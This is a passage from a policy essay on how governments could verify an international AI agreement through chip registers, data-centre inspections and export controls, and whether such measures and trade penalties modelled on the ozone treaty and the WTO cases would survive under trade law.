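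According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres did what their owners reported and that the country has no undeclared ones. For declared data centres, they could use security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, or power meters. If the meters suggest that the chips ran at full load for 90 days and the owner's records account for only 60, the owner would have to explain the other 30. Hidden data centres are harder to find, so inspectors would rely more on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

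Harack and colleagues propose a way to check secret work without exposing it. While a company trains a model, its machines turn the data into a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but if the company later swaps the data, the string no longer matches. The company then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. A program there checks the data against the rules and reports only the result.

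To check compliance, a government would need a register of advanced chips, inspections of data centres, records of computing use, and limits on chip exports to countries outside the agreement. Without export limits, a company could move its forbidden training run to a country that hadn't signed.

| What verification needs | Trade rule it touches | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Most-favoured-nation treatment | Small, if exporters report every sale |
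| Data-centre inspections | Trade secrets (TRIPS Article 39) | Small, if inspectors keep secrets |
| Records of computing use | Trade secrets; clauses in some trade deals | Small, except under deals like Malaysia's |
| Limits on exports to non-parties | Ban on export restrictions (GATT Article XI); most-favoured-nation treatment | Serious without an exception |

A register of chips inside a country raises no trade issue. But to track chips that cross borders, a government would have to make exporters report their sales, and GATT's most-favoured-nation duty covers export formalities as well as tariffs. A government that required reports on sales to Thailand but not to Japan would have to justify the difference. It could avoid this by requiring the same short report for every sale.

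The main trade-law issue with inspections is protecting companies' secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let companies stop others from obtaining or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", which includes breach of confidence. An inspector who passes a training method to a rival company would be acting in that manner, but one who visits a data centre under a published law and keeps what she saw confidential would not. The article therefore gives governments a reason to punish leaks but little reason to refuse inspections. Its stricter rule for test data that companies submit to regulators covers only medicines and farm chemicals.

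Companies may not find this reassuring if the inspector works for a government with AI companies of its own. A neutral data centre is attractive for this reason. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without making governments or companies reveal their secrets.

Records of computing use raise the same issue, and a trade deal could add to it in Malaysia, which hosts many data centres that use American chips. Malaysia's unratified deal with the United States protects American companies' proprietary knowledge, and a cloud company would surely argue that this includes its customers' computing records. If the deal took effect, Malaysia would have trouble enforcing a verification scheme that the United States hadn't joined.

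Export limits are the hardest measures to reconcile with trade law. GATT Article XI forbids bans, quotas and similar restrictions on exports, though it allows export taxes, which the US Constitution forbids. In 2014 WTO judges ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended as a way to conserve the minerals. A chip export licence that officials can refuse is also a restriction, and refusing it only to countries outside an AI agreement breaks most-favoured-nation treatment, so the parties would need an exception to both rules.

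### When can a government plead security?

GATT Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, the arms trade or supplying a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATS and TRIPS contain nearly the same words. No panel interpreted any of these provisions until 2019.

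That case was *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia stopped many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia answered that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel had no power to review them. The United States, though not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel couldn't judge the matter.

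The panel disagreed with both. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint its reasoning, which has several steps:

- Whether a war or emergency exists is a fact that a panel can check. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political or economic quarrels aren't enough.
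- The government must have acted during the emergency.
- The government may define its own security interests, but in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
- The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.
- If it passes all this, the government alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

Russia won because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as an armed conflict. The panel also looked at the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

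The United States did worse when it used the exception itself. In 2018 it put tariffs on steel and aluminium in the name of national security. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports that the United States argued the global oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. In December 2022 panels rejected this argument in cases that China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought. Third World Network reported that the panels found the tariffs broke the most-favoured-nation rule and the limits on American tariffs, and that the exception excused neither breach.

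*US – Origin Marking* followed less than two weeks later. The United States had ordered that goods made in Hong Kong carry a label naming China, after Beijing tightened its control over the city. The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were very worried about human rights there, but held that the situation hadn't "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in The Star, *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US*, 2022). The panel understood an emergency to mean something like a breakdown in relations between countries, and Hong Kong and the United States were still trading fairly normally.

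The American government kept the tariffs and the labels and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear appeals. According to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, this put the steel cases on hold indefinitely. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* page lists the Hong Kong case as "Pending".

### An agreement signed in peacetime

Suppose 30 countries agree to let inspectors check any very large training run, and to stop selling advanced chips to countries that refuse. If a country outside the agreement complained to the WTO, could the 30 rely on the security exception?

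The emergency clause would probably not protect the thirty governments that signed the treaty. They would be on good terms with each other, and some of the countries they refuse to supply may be friendly ones that simply didn't want inspectors, so a panel looking for a breakdown in relations wouldn't find one. The clause also covers only measures that a government takes during an emergency, whereas verification is meant to prevent one. The clause might well apply after an AI-enabled attack on several countries' hospitals, but that would be late to start building a register.

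The military clause provides the best argument under the exception, at least for countries with large armed forces. A country could argue that any advanced chip may end up in a weapons laboratory, and that nobody can tell a civilian chip from a military one after delivery. The argument is weaker for a ban that also stops sales to universities and hospitals in a small neutral country, since the *Russia* panel wanted a "close and genuine relationship" between such a measure and its aim. Working inspections would also undermine the argument for a blanket ban, because inspectors could tell civilian use from military use.

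Nuclear trade does not have this problem. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can check it. GATT, drafted in 1947, explicitly names nuclear materials but not computer chips.

Another clause in Article XXI, which applies even without an emergency, protects whatever a member does to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. If the UN Security Council ordered all countries to limit chip exports to places that refuse inspection, the limits would be lawful. The Council did something similar in 2004, when it required every country to control exports that could help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an order, but two of them are the United States and China, and an AI agreement would be much less useful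 without both of them anyway.

The parties could also use GATT's general exception for protecting human life and health. They would have to show that the export limits were necessary and didn't discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. The United States made its condition flexible in the shrimp dispute, and the parties could do the same by allowing chip sales to any data centre that accepts monitoring, whether or not its government has signed.

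Baker and colleagues arrive at a similar design for a different reason. They note that the United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, which also blocks harmless uses. If governments could verify what buyers do with the chips, companies could sell more of them without giving up the security aim. Chip companies would therefore prefer the version that is also easiest to defend at the WTO.

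But a government that hasn't signed can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The exporters could stop further sales but couldn't recover the chips already sold. The parties might therefore want to limit how many chips any non-party can hold, and they would have to explain that limit to a panel.

### The American view: each country judges for itself

The United States wants WTO members to end this kind of case. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), submitted in March, asks for an official interpretation of the security exceptions. Under the wording quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether a measure is necessary and whether one of the required circumstances exists. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Shaw (2026) told a congressional committee that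 the administration had made the same point in a December 2025 paper. The position predates Trump, according to USTR (2022), which claimed when it rejected the steel rulings that the United States had held it consistently for more than 70 years.

The paper's practical argument is that litigation over security is "futile", because no government will drop a measure it thinks vital on a panel's advice. The American response to the steel and Hong Kong rulings supports this, although a country's own refusal to comply is slightly odd evidence for it to cite. There is also a textual argument, since the *Russia* panel admitted that the grammar allows "which it considers" to cover the whole sentence, including the list of circumstances.

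I think the panel's reading is better, because a list that each government can interpret as it likes doesn't limit anything. The delegate's warning in 1947 suggests that the American drafters saw this too. If each country judged for itself, the 30 countries in the example could refuse chips to anyone, but China could cut off rare earths in the same way, and a government that disliked a foreign AI law could call its tariffs a security measure.

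The Biden administration proposed a compromise in December 2024. A panel would leave the security measure alone, but a country that lost trade because of it could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which claims that a lawful measure has deprived a member of benefits it had reason to expect. The usual remedy is some compensation, such as lower tariffs elsewhere. That would suit an AI agreement fairly well, because the parties could keep their export limits and compensate the countries that lost trade. The Trump administration's paper doesn't make clear whether the United States still supports the idea.

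An official interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members, and in practice they decide by consensus, so the American proposal is unlikely to pass soon. This hardly matters for American measures, since the United States can already block any ruling by appealing it. It matters more for Europe, because the EU and China have both agreed to binding appeals under the MPIA. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the EU blocked their sale to China under an AI agreement that China hadn't joined, China could take the case to a ruling that the EU had promised to obey.

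### China's complaint about chip controls

China has an open case on this subject, DS615. On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, it asked the United States for formal talks, known as consultations, about the chip controls that the Biden administration had introduced that October. According to USTR's summary, the dispute covers advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technologies going to China. China said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far, as Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*.

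Little has happened since. The United States let Taiwan join the talks but turned Russia away because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Taiwan had pointed out that its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In the letter accepting Taiwan, USTR repeated its position that the WTO can't review security matters. The WTO's annual report listed the dispute as "in consultations" at the end of 2022. China could have asked for a panel from February 2023, but it doesn't appear to have done so by December 2026.

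China would have a decent chance of winning. The controls restrict exports to particular countries, and the two governments trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year, which doesn't look like a breakdown in relations. But the American defence would be stronger than it was over steel, because the Commerce Department justified the controls from the start by the military uses of advanced computing. The United States could therefore rely on the military clause without having to prove an emergency.

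Winning might not help China much. The United States could block the ruling, and the reasoning against American chip licences could also apply to Chinese licences for rare earths. China has gained more from withholding rare earths than from any WTO case, so it has little reason to pursue this one.

### Export controls as AI policy

Governments already use export controls to decide who can use AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) describes an order, made on national security grounds, to keep foreign nationals from using the models, Fable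 5 and Mythos 5. A company can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models instead of blocking only foreigners.

No American law requires a safety test before release, yet this order kept two models off the market for almost three weeks. Trade law gave foreign customers very little protection. The order treated all foreign countries alike, so it's hard to call it a breach of most-favoured-nation treatment. Article XI covers products, and a model on a distant server probably isn't one. GATS mostly limits how a country treats incoming services, not how it restricts its own companies' sales abroad.

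The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes further. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires data centres anywhere that use advanced American-controlled chips to get a licence before providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of worries that buyers there pass them on. Sales to American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

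The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule closes a gap in the existing controls. It added, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's Treasury, which runs the AI talks with China, therefore also shapes the chip controls that China complains about.

China has begun to do the same with its own models. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed limits on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, and that the commerce ministry called the change routine and said it was not directed at any country.

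The AI rules cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as Chinese models above that size. China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents meant for defence or critical infrastructure. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and make sure that AI "remains under human control", which is the language used in the safety talks. But the same list includes 12 solar technologies, for which loss of control is not a concern.

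The draft covers putting restricted models on servers abroad but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore still pay to use the models while the weights stayed in China. If posting the weights online also counts as an export, the strongest Chinese models may stop being free to download. American testers would then lose their easiest way to examine them, and each country would know equally little about the other's best models.

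### Do chip controls make verification easier?

Export controls give governments some of the information a chip register would need, since a licence application names the buyer, the quantity and the destination. The November rule comes closer to recording computing use, because a data centre in Singapore has to find out who owns its customers before it can know whether it needs a licence. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start by tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, alone or with a few partners, and then widen the effort. American officials have in effect started, though not for the sake of an agreement.

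Export controls also give the exporter something to offer. The United States could promise more chips to any country that lets inspectors see how it uses them. A government can't make that offer if it already sells chips freely or has vowed never to sell them. Chinese officials may doubt, however, that any amount of inspection would get the controls lifted, because American officials describe them as a way to stay ahead of China.

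The first argument against controls is that they encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to track. A company that bought chips through a front in a third country can't declare them without getting its supplier arrested. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a secret training run needs 20,000 chips. Without controls, a country buys 500,000 foreign chips openly, and the register misses 2% of them, or 10,000. With controls, the country gets only 300,000, but so many are smuggled that the register misses 10%, or 30,000. The country has fewer chips under controls, but inspectors can be less confident that it isn't doing a secret run, because the missing chips are now enough for one.

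Better training methods make this problem worse every year because they reduce the number of chips a secret training run needs. An agreement could reduce the problem by opening with an amnesty, in which each side declares its smuggled chips and nobody prosecutes the sellers. The American government would have to drop its current prosecutions of those sellers.

Chips that China makes itself are a larger problem than smuggled ones. They never appear in American licence records, and the United States can only estimate how many are made. If China made 400,000 a year and outsiders' estimates were accurate only to within 10%, they could be off by 40,000 chips, enough for two secret training runs. Every control that pushes Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers shrinks the part of the market that American officials can see.

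Export controls have also damaged trust in using the chips for verification. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a model it sold there. Nvidia denied having any. But a Chinese official who suspects that American chips secretly send data to the US government won't want them to send data to inspectors either. Harack and colleagues think that adding new checking features to chips would take years and might need the cooperation of both Nvidia and Huawei. They are more hopeful about separate devices outside the chips. Engineers might develop these within months, and both sides could take them apart and examine them. The devices could also work with Chinese chips, so verification needn't depend on who made the hardware.

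Nobody has tried to verify an AI agreement, so we can't tell from the evidence which effect is larger. Licences that come with reporting and a realistic chance of approval probably help verification, because they give buyers a reason to buy openly. Flat bans probably make verification harder, and do more harm the longer they last. American leverage is temporary, because once Chinese factories can supply most of what Chinese developers need, China won't accept many inspections in exchange for American chips.

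## Could trade penalties hold an AI safety agreement together?

American chip controls depend on who the buyer is, not on how safely the buyer's country develops AI, so they give governments little reason to adopt safety rules. Trade limits could give them a reason if countries imposed them only on governments that refuse the rules and lifted them once those governments accept. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, limits trade with non-members in this way, and every country eventually joined. But a country will join to avoid a penalty only if it expects its trading partners to impose it, even though they would lose trade too.

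### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed the most detailed plan of this kind for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would write minimum safety standards and certify countries, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would need laws that match the standards and a regulator able to enforce them.

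Their sample rules would require licences for companies that train models with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence, and would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. National regulators would inspect the companies, because international inspectors might pass a leading developer's methods to its rivals. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

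Member governments would enforce the agreement's safety standards through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop selling that country advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring members to impose these restrictions to keep their own certificates. Restricting trade costs money, so each member would normally hope the others would do it, but under this rule a member that didn't take part would lose access to the other members' markets. The drawback is that if one large market left the agreement, others might follow.

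The plan borrows from bodies that already judge governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well countries supervise their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own checks. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until September 2023, no matter how safe each airline was.

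The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering fell.

They thought governments could settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. Governments have since held several AI summits without creating a body that certifies countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warned that tying chip sales to membership could hurt the American chip industry and reduce the country's technological lead, but still favoured consistent rules across countries because strict rules in one push risky projects into another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*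 (2026) mentions researcher Haydn Belfield's narrower idea of a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

Certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain AI practices outright while others allow them with conditions. Reporting duties differ in whether they specify a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and consequences for companies that don't report. Certifiers would face the equivalence problem again, since they would have to decide whether two countries' whole systems of AI law protect people equally well.

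### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut, and later to end, their production and use of CFCs. They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, to ban from import. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes exemptions like this as common in environmental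 treaties that restrict trade with non-members.

Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. By 1997 it had 163 members, and in 2009 every country belonged.

The trade ban wasn't the only reason to join the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes for CFCs could be on the market within five years if companies had the right incentives. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that paid their additional costs. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and rich members added $80 million to cover India and China, so money probably mattered a lot to the two largest developing countries. South Korea, which exported electronics and refrigerators, had more reason to fear the ban, and joined in 1992.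 The OECD concluded that isolating the effect of the trade measures was "not at all straightforward".

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the ban more credit, writing that the threat was enough and members never had to impose it. According to the OECD's dates, the ban did take effect, but it probably had little trade left to block because the main producers had joined. Barrett persuasively explains why countries believed the threat. If members had cut their own production and kept buying CFCs abroad, factories would have moved to non-members and the cuts would have achieved little, so members had their own reason to ban the imports.

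Governments have since added a membership threshold to such a ban. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers another group of refrigerant gases, bars members from trading those gases with non-members from 2033 if at least 70 countries have joined. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes the effect as positive feedback, in which each new member adds to the pressure on countries that haven't joined.

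The Montreal Protocol also told members to consider barring goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 technical experts advised that detecting these goods would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer, and members dropped the idea. Trager and colleagues' import limit would have the same problem. It is easy to identify a chatbot from an uncertified country, but hard to tell whether engineers used it to design a car.

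### Diamonds and the WTO waiver

The Kimberley Process is a scheme to stop rebel armies from paying for wars with diamonds. Participating governments certify each shipment of rough diamonds and trade them only with each other. The scheme began in 2003, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In 2004 the participants expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could mine, and readmitted it in 2007.

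Refusing to trade with non-participants breaks the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule and its ban on export restrictions. Several participants therefore asked for a waiver, which lets members depart from a rule for a limited time. Members granted it in May 2003 and have renewed it since. The UK cites the waiver in a WTO database of trade restrictions to justify its diamond controls.

The scheme has been much stricter with small producers than with large ones. Participants kept an embargo on the Central African Republic for 11 years, until November 2024, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. They have not embargoed Russia, one of the largest producers. The scheme decides by consensus, and the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accused Russia of using that rule to block even discussion of its war in Ukraine.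 The EU and the G7 countries banned Russian diamonds separately, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024). The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds also covers only those used by rebels, not governments, and participants failed to agree on a wider definition in November 2025.

An AI organisation that needed its largest members' consent for each penalty would probably end up the same way. Trager and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting an independent non-profit body instead of a UN agency, but member governments would still have to apply the trade limits.

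### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked how large a trade penalty would have to be to make countries cut their carbon emissions. As with safety rules, most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to others, so each prefers to let the others cut. Members of the proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods unrelated to carbon.

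Nordhaus tested this with a model of 15 countries and regions, trying four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no country joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 3% captured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every country to join. With moderate tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries chose to pay the penalty rather than join. A strict AI agreement could fail in the same way, protecting people less than a milder one that more countries accept.

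One of Nordhaus's examples shows what drives these results. The other rich countries have joined at $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gains $36.7 billion by joining, because it collects tariffs from the countries that stay out. Overall, joining is then better by $44.1 billion.

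Most of that incentive comes from members profiting from their own tariffs, which economists think a large country can do if foreign exporters cut their prices. The 2025 tariffs cast doubt on this, since Americans seem to have borne most of their cost. Without that profit, the United States would still gain from joining, but by only $7.4 billion, so it would stay out if imposing the tariffs cost it more than that.

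Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate. He proposed changing trade law to permit the penalty tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, and he warned of the danger to the trading system.

### When does a country believe the penalty?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining an AI safety agreement would cost a country $5 billion, mostly because its companies would have to delay products for testing. If the penalty for staying out is $3 billion, the country stays out. If the penalty is $8 billion, it joins as long as it thinks the chance of the members imposing it is above 62.5% (5 divided by 8).

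That chance depends on what the penalty costs the members. Say that shutting out the country's untested AI would spare them harm worth 4.

| Penalty for staying out | Members' cost of imposing it | Harm members avoid | Do members impose it? | The country's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Stays out |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Joins |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | No | Stays out |

In the last row the penalty is large enough, but the members would lose 2 by imposing it, so the country expects them to back down. Barrett observes that harsher punishments are usually less credible for this reason. The members might still impose the penalty if other countries were watching. If backing down would lead two more countries to leave, each causing a harm of 4, it would make sense to lose 2 now. Trager and colleagues' condition has a similar effect, since a member that refused to punish would face the penalty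 itself.

Payments to the country can replace part of the threat. If the members pay 3 towards its costs, joining costs it only 2, so the small penalty of 3 is enough. The members gain 1 overall, because they avoid harm worth 4. The ozone fund worked on the same principle.

The penalty also depends on the size of the club. Suppose the penalty of 8 comes equally from 20 members, so each adds 0.4. The country joins once 13 others have, since 12 would bring a penalty of only 4.8. The penalty therefore can't motivate the first members, so a club has to begin with governments that want the rules anyway.

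### What the shrimp case would require

Nordhaus's uniform tariff would break WTO law because it would discriminate between WTO members and exceed the maximum tariffs many countries have agreed to. Amending those two rules requires every member's acceptance. Limits on AI products alone have a better chance of being legal, because the WTO eventually allowed the United States to restrict imports of shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles.

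Under the American shrimp law of 1989, the State Department certified countries one by one, much as the AI organisation would. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in October 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the law's aim. GATT lets members restrict trade to conserve natural resources, and the United States had an interest in the sea turtles the law protected because they migrated through American waters.

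But the Appellate Body objected to how the United States had applied the law. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but not seriously with the four complainants. Some Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, while countries in other regions had four months. Countries denied a certificate received no formal hearing or written reasons. American officials also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country.

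The United States then became more flexible and negotiated with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia brought a second complaint and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but didn't have to reach an agreement, because otherwise any one country could veto the measure.

An import limit on AI could meet most of these conditions. Members would have to offer serious talks to every affected country, including China, and accept different safety systems that worked as well as their own. They could show an interest more easily than in the turtle case, because a chatbot can cause harm anywhere. They could then use the exception for human life and health.

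Certifying countries instead of companies would be harder to defend. A careful developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position as the fishermen with turtle-safe nets. The club could let such a developer apply for its own inspection, but the developer's home government might forbid it.

Trager and colleagues judged both import and export limits compatible with trade law at first sight. Their view is more convincing for imports, because export limits also break GATT's ban on export restrictions, and the security exception gives weak cover in peacetime. They also expected the organisation's rules to count as international standards under the TBT Agreement. Under the ruling in the tuna case, that could work if any WTO member may join, but not if membership is by invitation.

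A waiver would remove most of this uncertainty, but it must have an end date and in practice needs consensus. The diamond waiver passed because hardly any government wanted to defend trade in conflict diamonds. An AI waiver would target WTO members that had refused the safety rules, and any of them could block it.

### Retaliation, downloads and protectionism

The United States or China could answer a penalty with one of its own. In the example above, imposing the penalty of 8 costs the members 2. If retaliation cost them another 3, the total of 5 would exceed the 4 they save, so they would back down. The United States suspended its blacklist rule in Busan to get rare earths, and smaller economies would find it even harder to hold out.

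A club could still work if both powers belonged to it and aimed its penalties at everyone else. The nuclear powers cooperate in this way to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues note that powerful countries have less in common on AI, although they do share an interest in keeping smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. Such a club would be powerful but unpopular. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries outside the council were angry that a few states might decide for all.

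Customs checks can't stop people from downloading model weights, but members of the agreement could police companies instead. They could forbid businesses to sell services built on uncertified models and fine those that did, as governments already fine banks that ignore money-laundering rules. Large companies would mostly obey, but criminals and many hobbyists wouldn't. The penalty would therefore reduce a foreign developer's income without keeping its model out of the country.

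A ban on AI imports would also hurt some countries much more than others. Nordhaus found that tariffs based only on the carbon in imports did little to persuade countries to join, partly because so much carbon comes from things they barely export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. A country that trains dangerous models but mainly exports clothes and coffee could similarly ignore a ban on its AI, so refusing to sell it chips would be a stronger penalty.

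Protectionism is the objection that better design could do most to address. Mexico's aviation regulator had real failings, but while Mexico's airlines couldn't add American routes, their American competitors could. A safety certificate for AI could likewise protect both the public and domestic companies, and those companies would lobby to keep foreign rivals uncertified. An outside body that publishes its reasons and reinspects by a fixed date would make it harder to exclude rivals this way. The ozone negotiators addressed a similar worry by limiting both production and consumption, so that no region's industry would gain an unfair advantage.

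Penalties can also weaken the rules. Barrett warns that governments may water down an agreement so that they never face its penalties. An AI organisation could end up certifying every large country under standards they all already met.

### What the ozone treaty had that AI lacks

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable". Few of them hold for AI.

| Condition | Ozone | AI |
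|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what to limit | Eight named chemicals at first | No agreed list of dangerous abilities or way to test for them |
| Detection at the border | Possible for chemicals and refrigerators | Possible for chips, but not for weights |
| Main producers | Joined at the start | The United States and China have no common rules |
| Replacement product | The same companies could sell it | Tested models, which may reach the market later |
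| Military value | Small | Large |

If the countries that produce the leading AI models stay out of an agreement, their absence mainly makes its threat of trade penalties less credible. A group of European and Asian countries that shut out uncertified American models would lose most of the best AI available, and its own companies would be the first to object. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, gave up very little by refusing foreign CFCs, because they were replacing them anyway.

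DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes once the treaty closed the market for the old chemicals. An AI developer might benefit similarly if certification kept out cheaper, untested competitors. But a company that expects to lead the industry by moving fast would rather have no delay, and its government may agree for military reasons.

Trade limits on chips come closest to the ozone case. Few companies make the most advanced chips, customs officers can count them, and a country that limits dangerous training at home has a clear reason not to supply chips for it abroad. But chip limits also conflict with trade law more than any other part of the plan, and they depend heavily on the United States, whose president opposes strong AI regulation.
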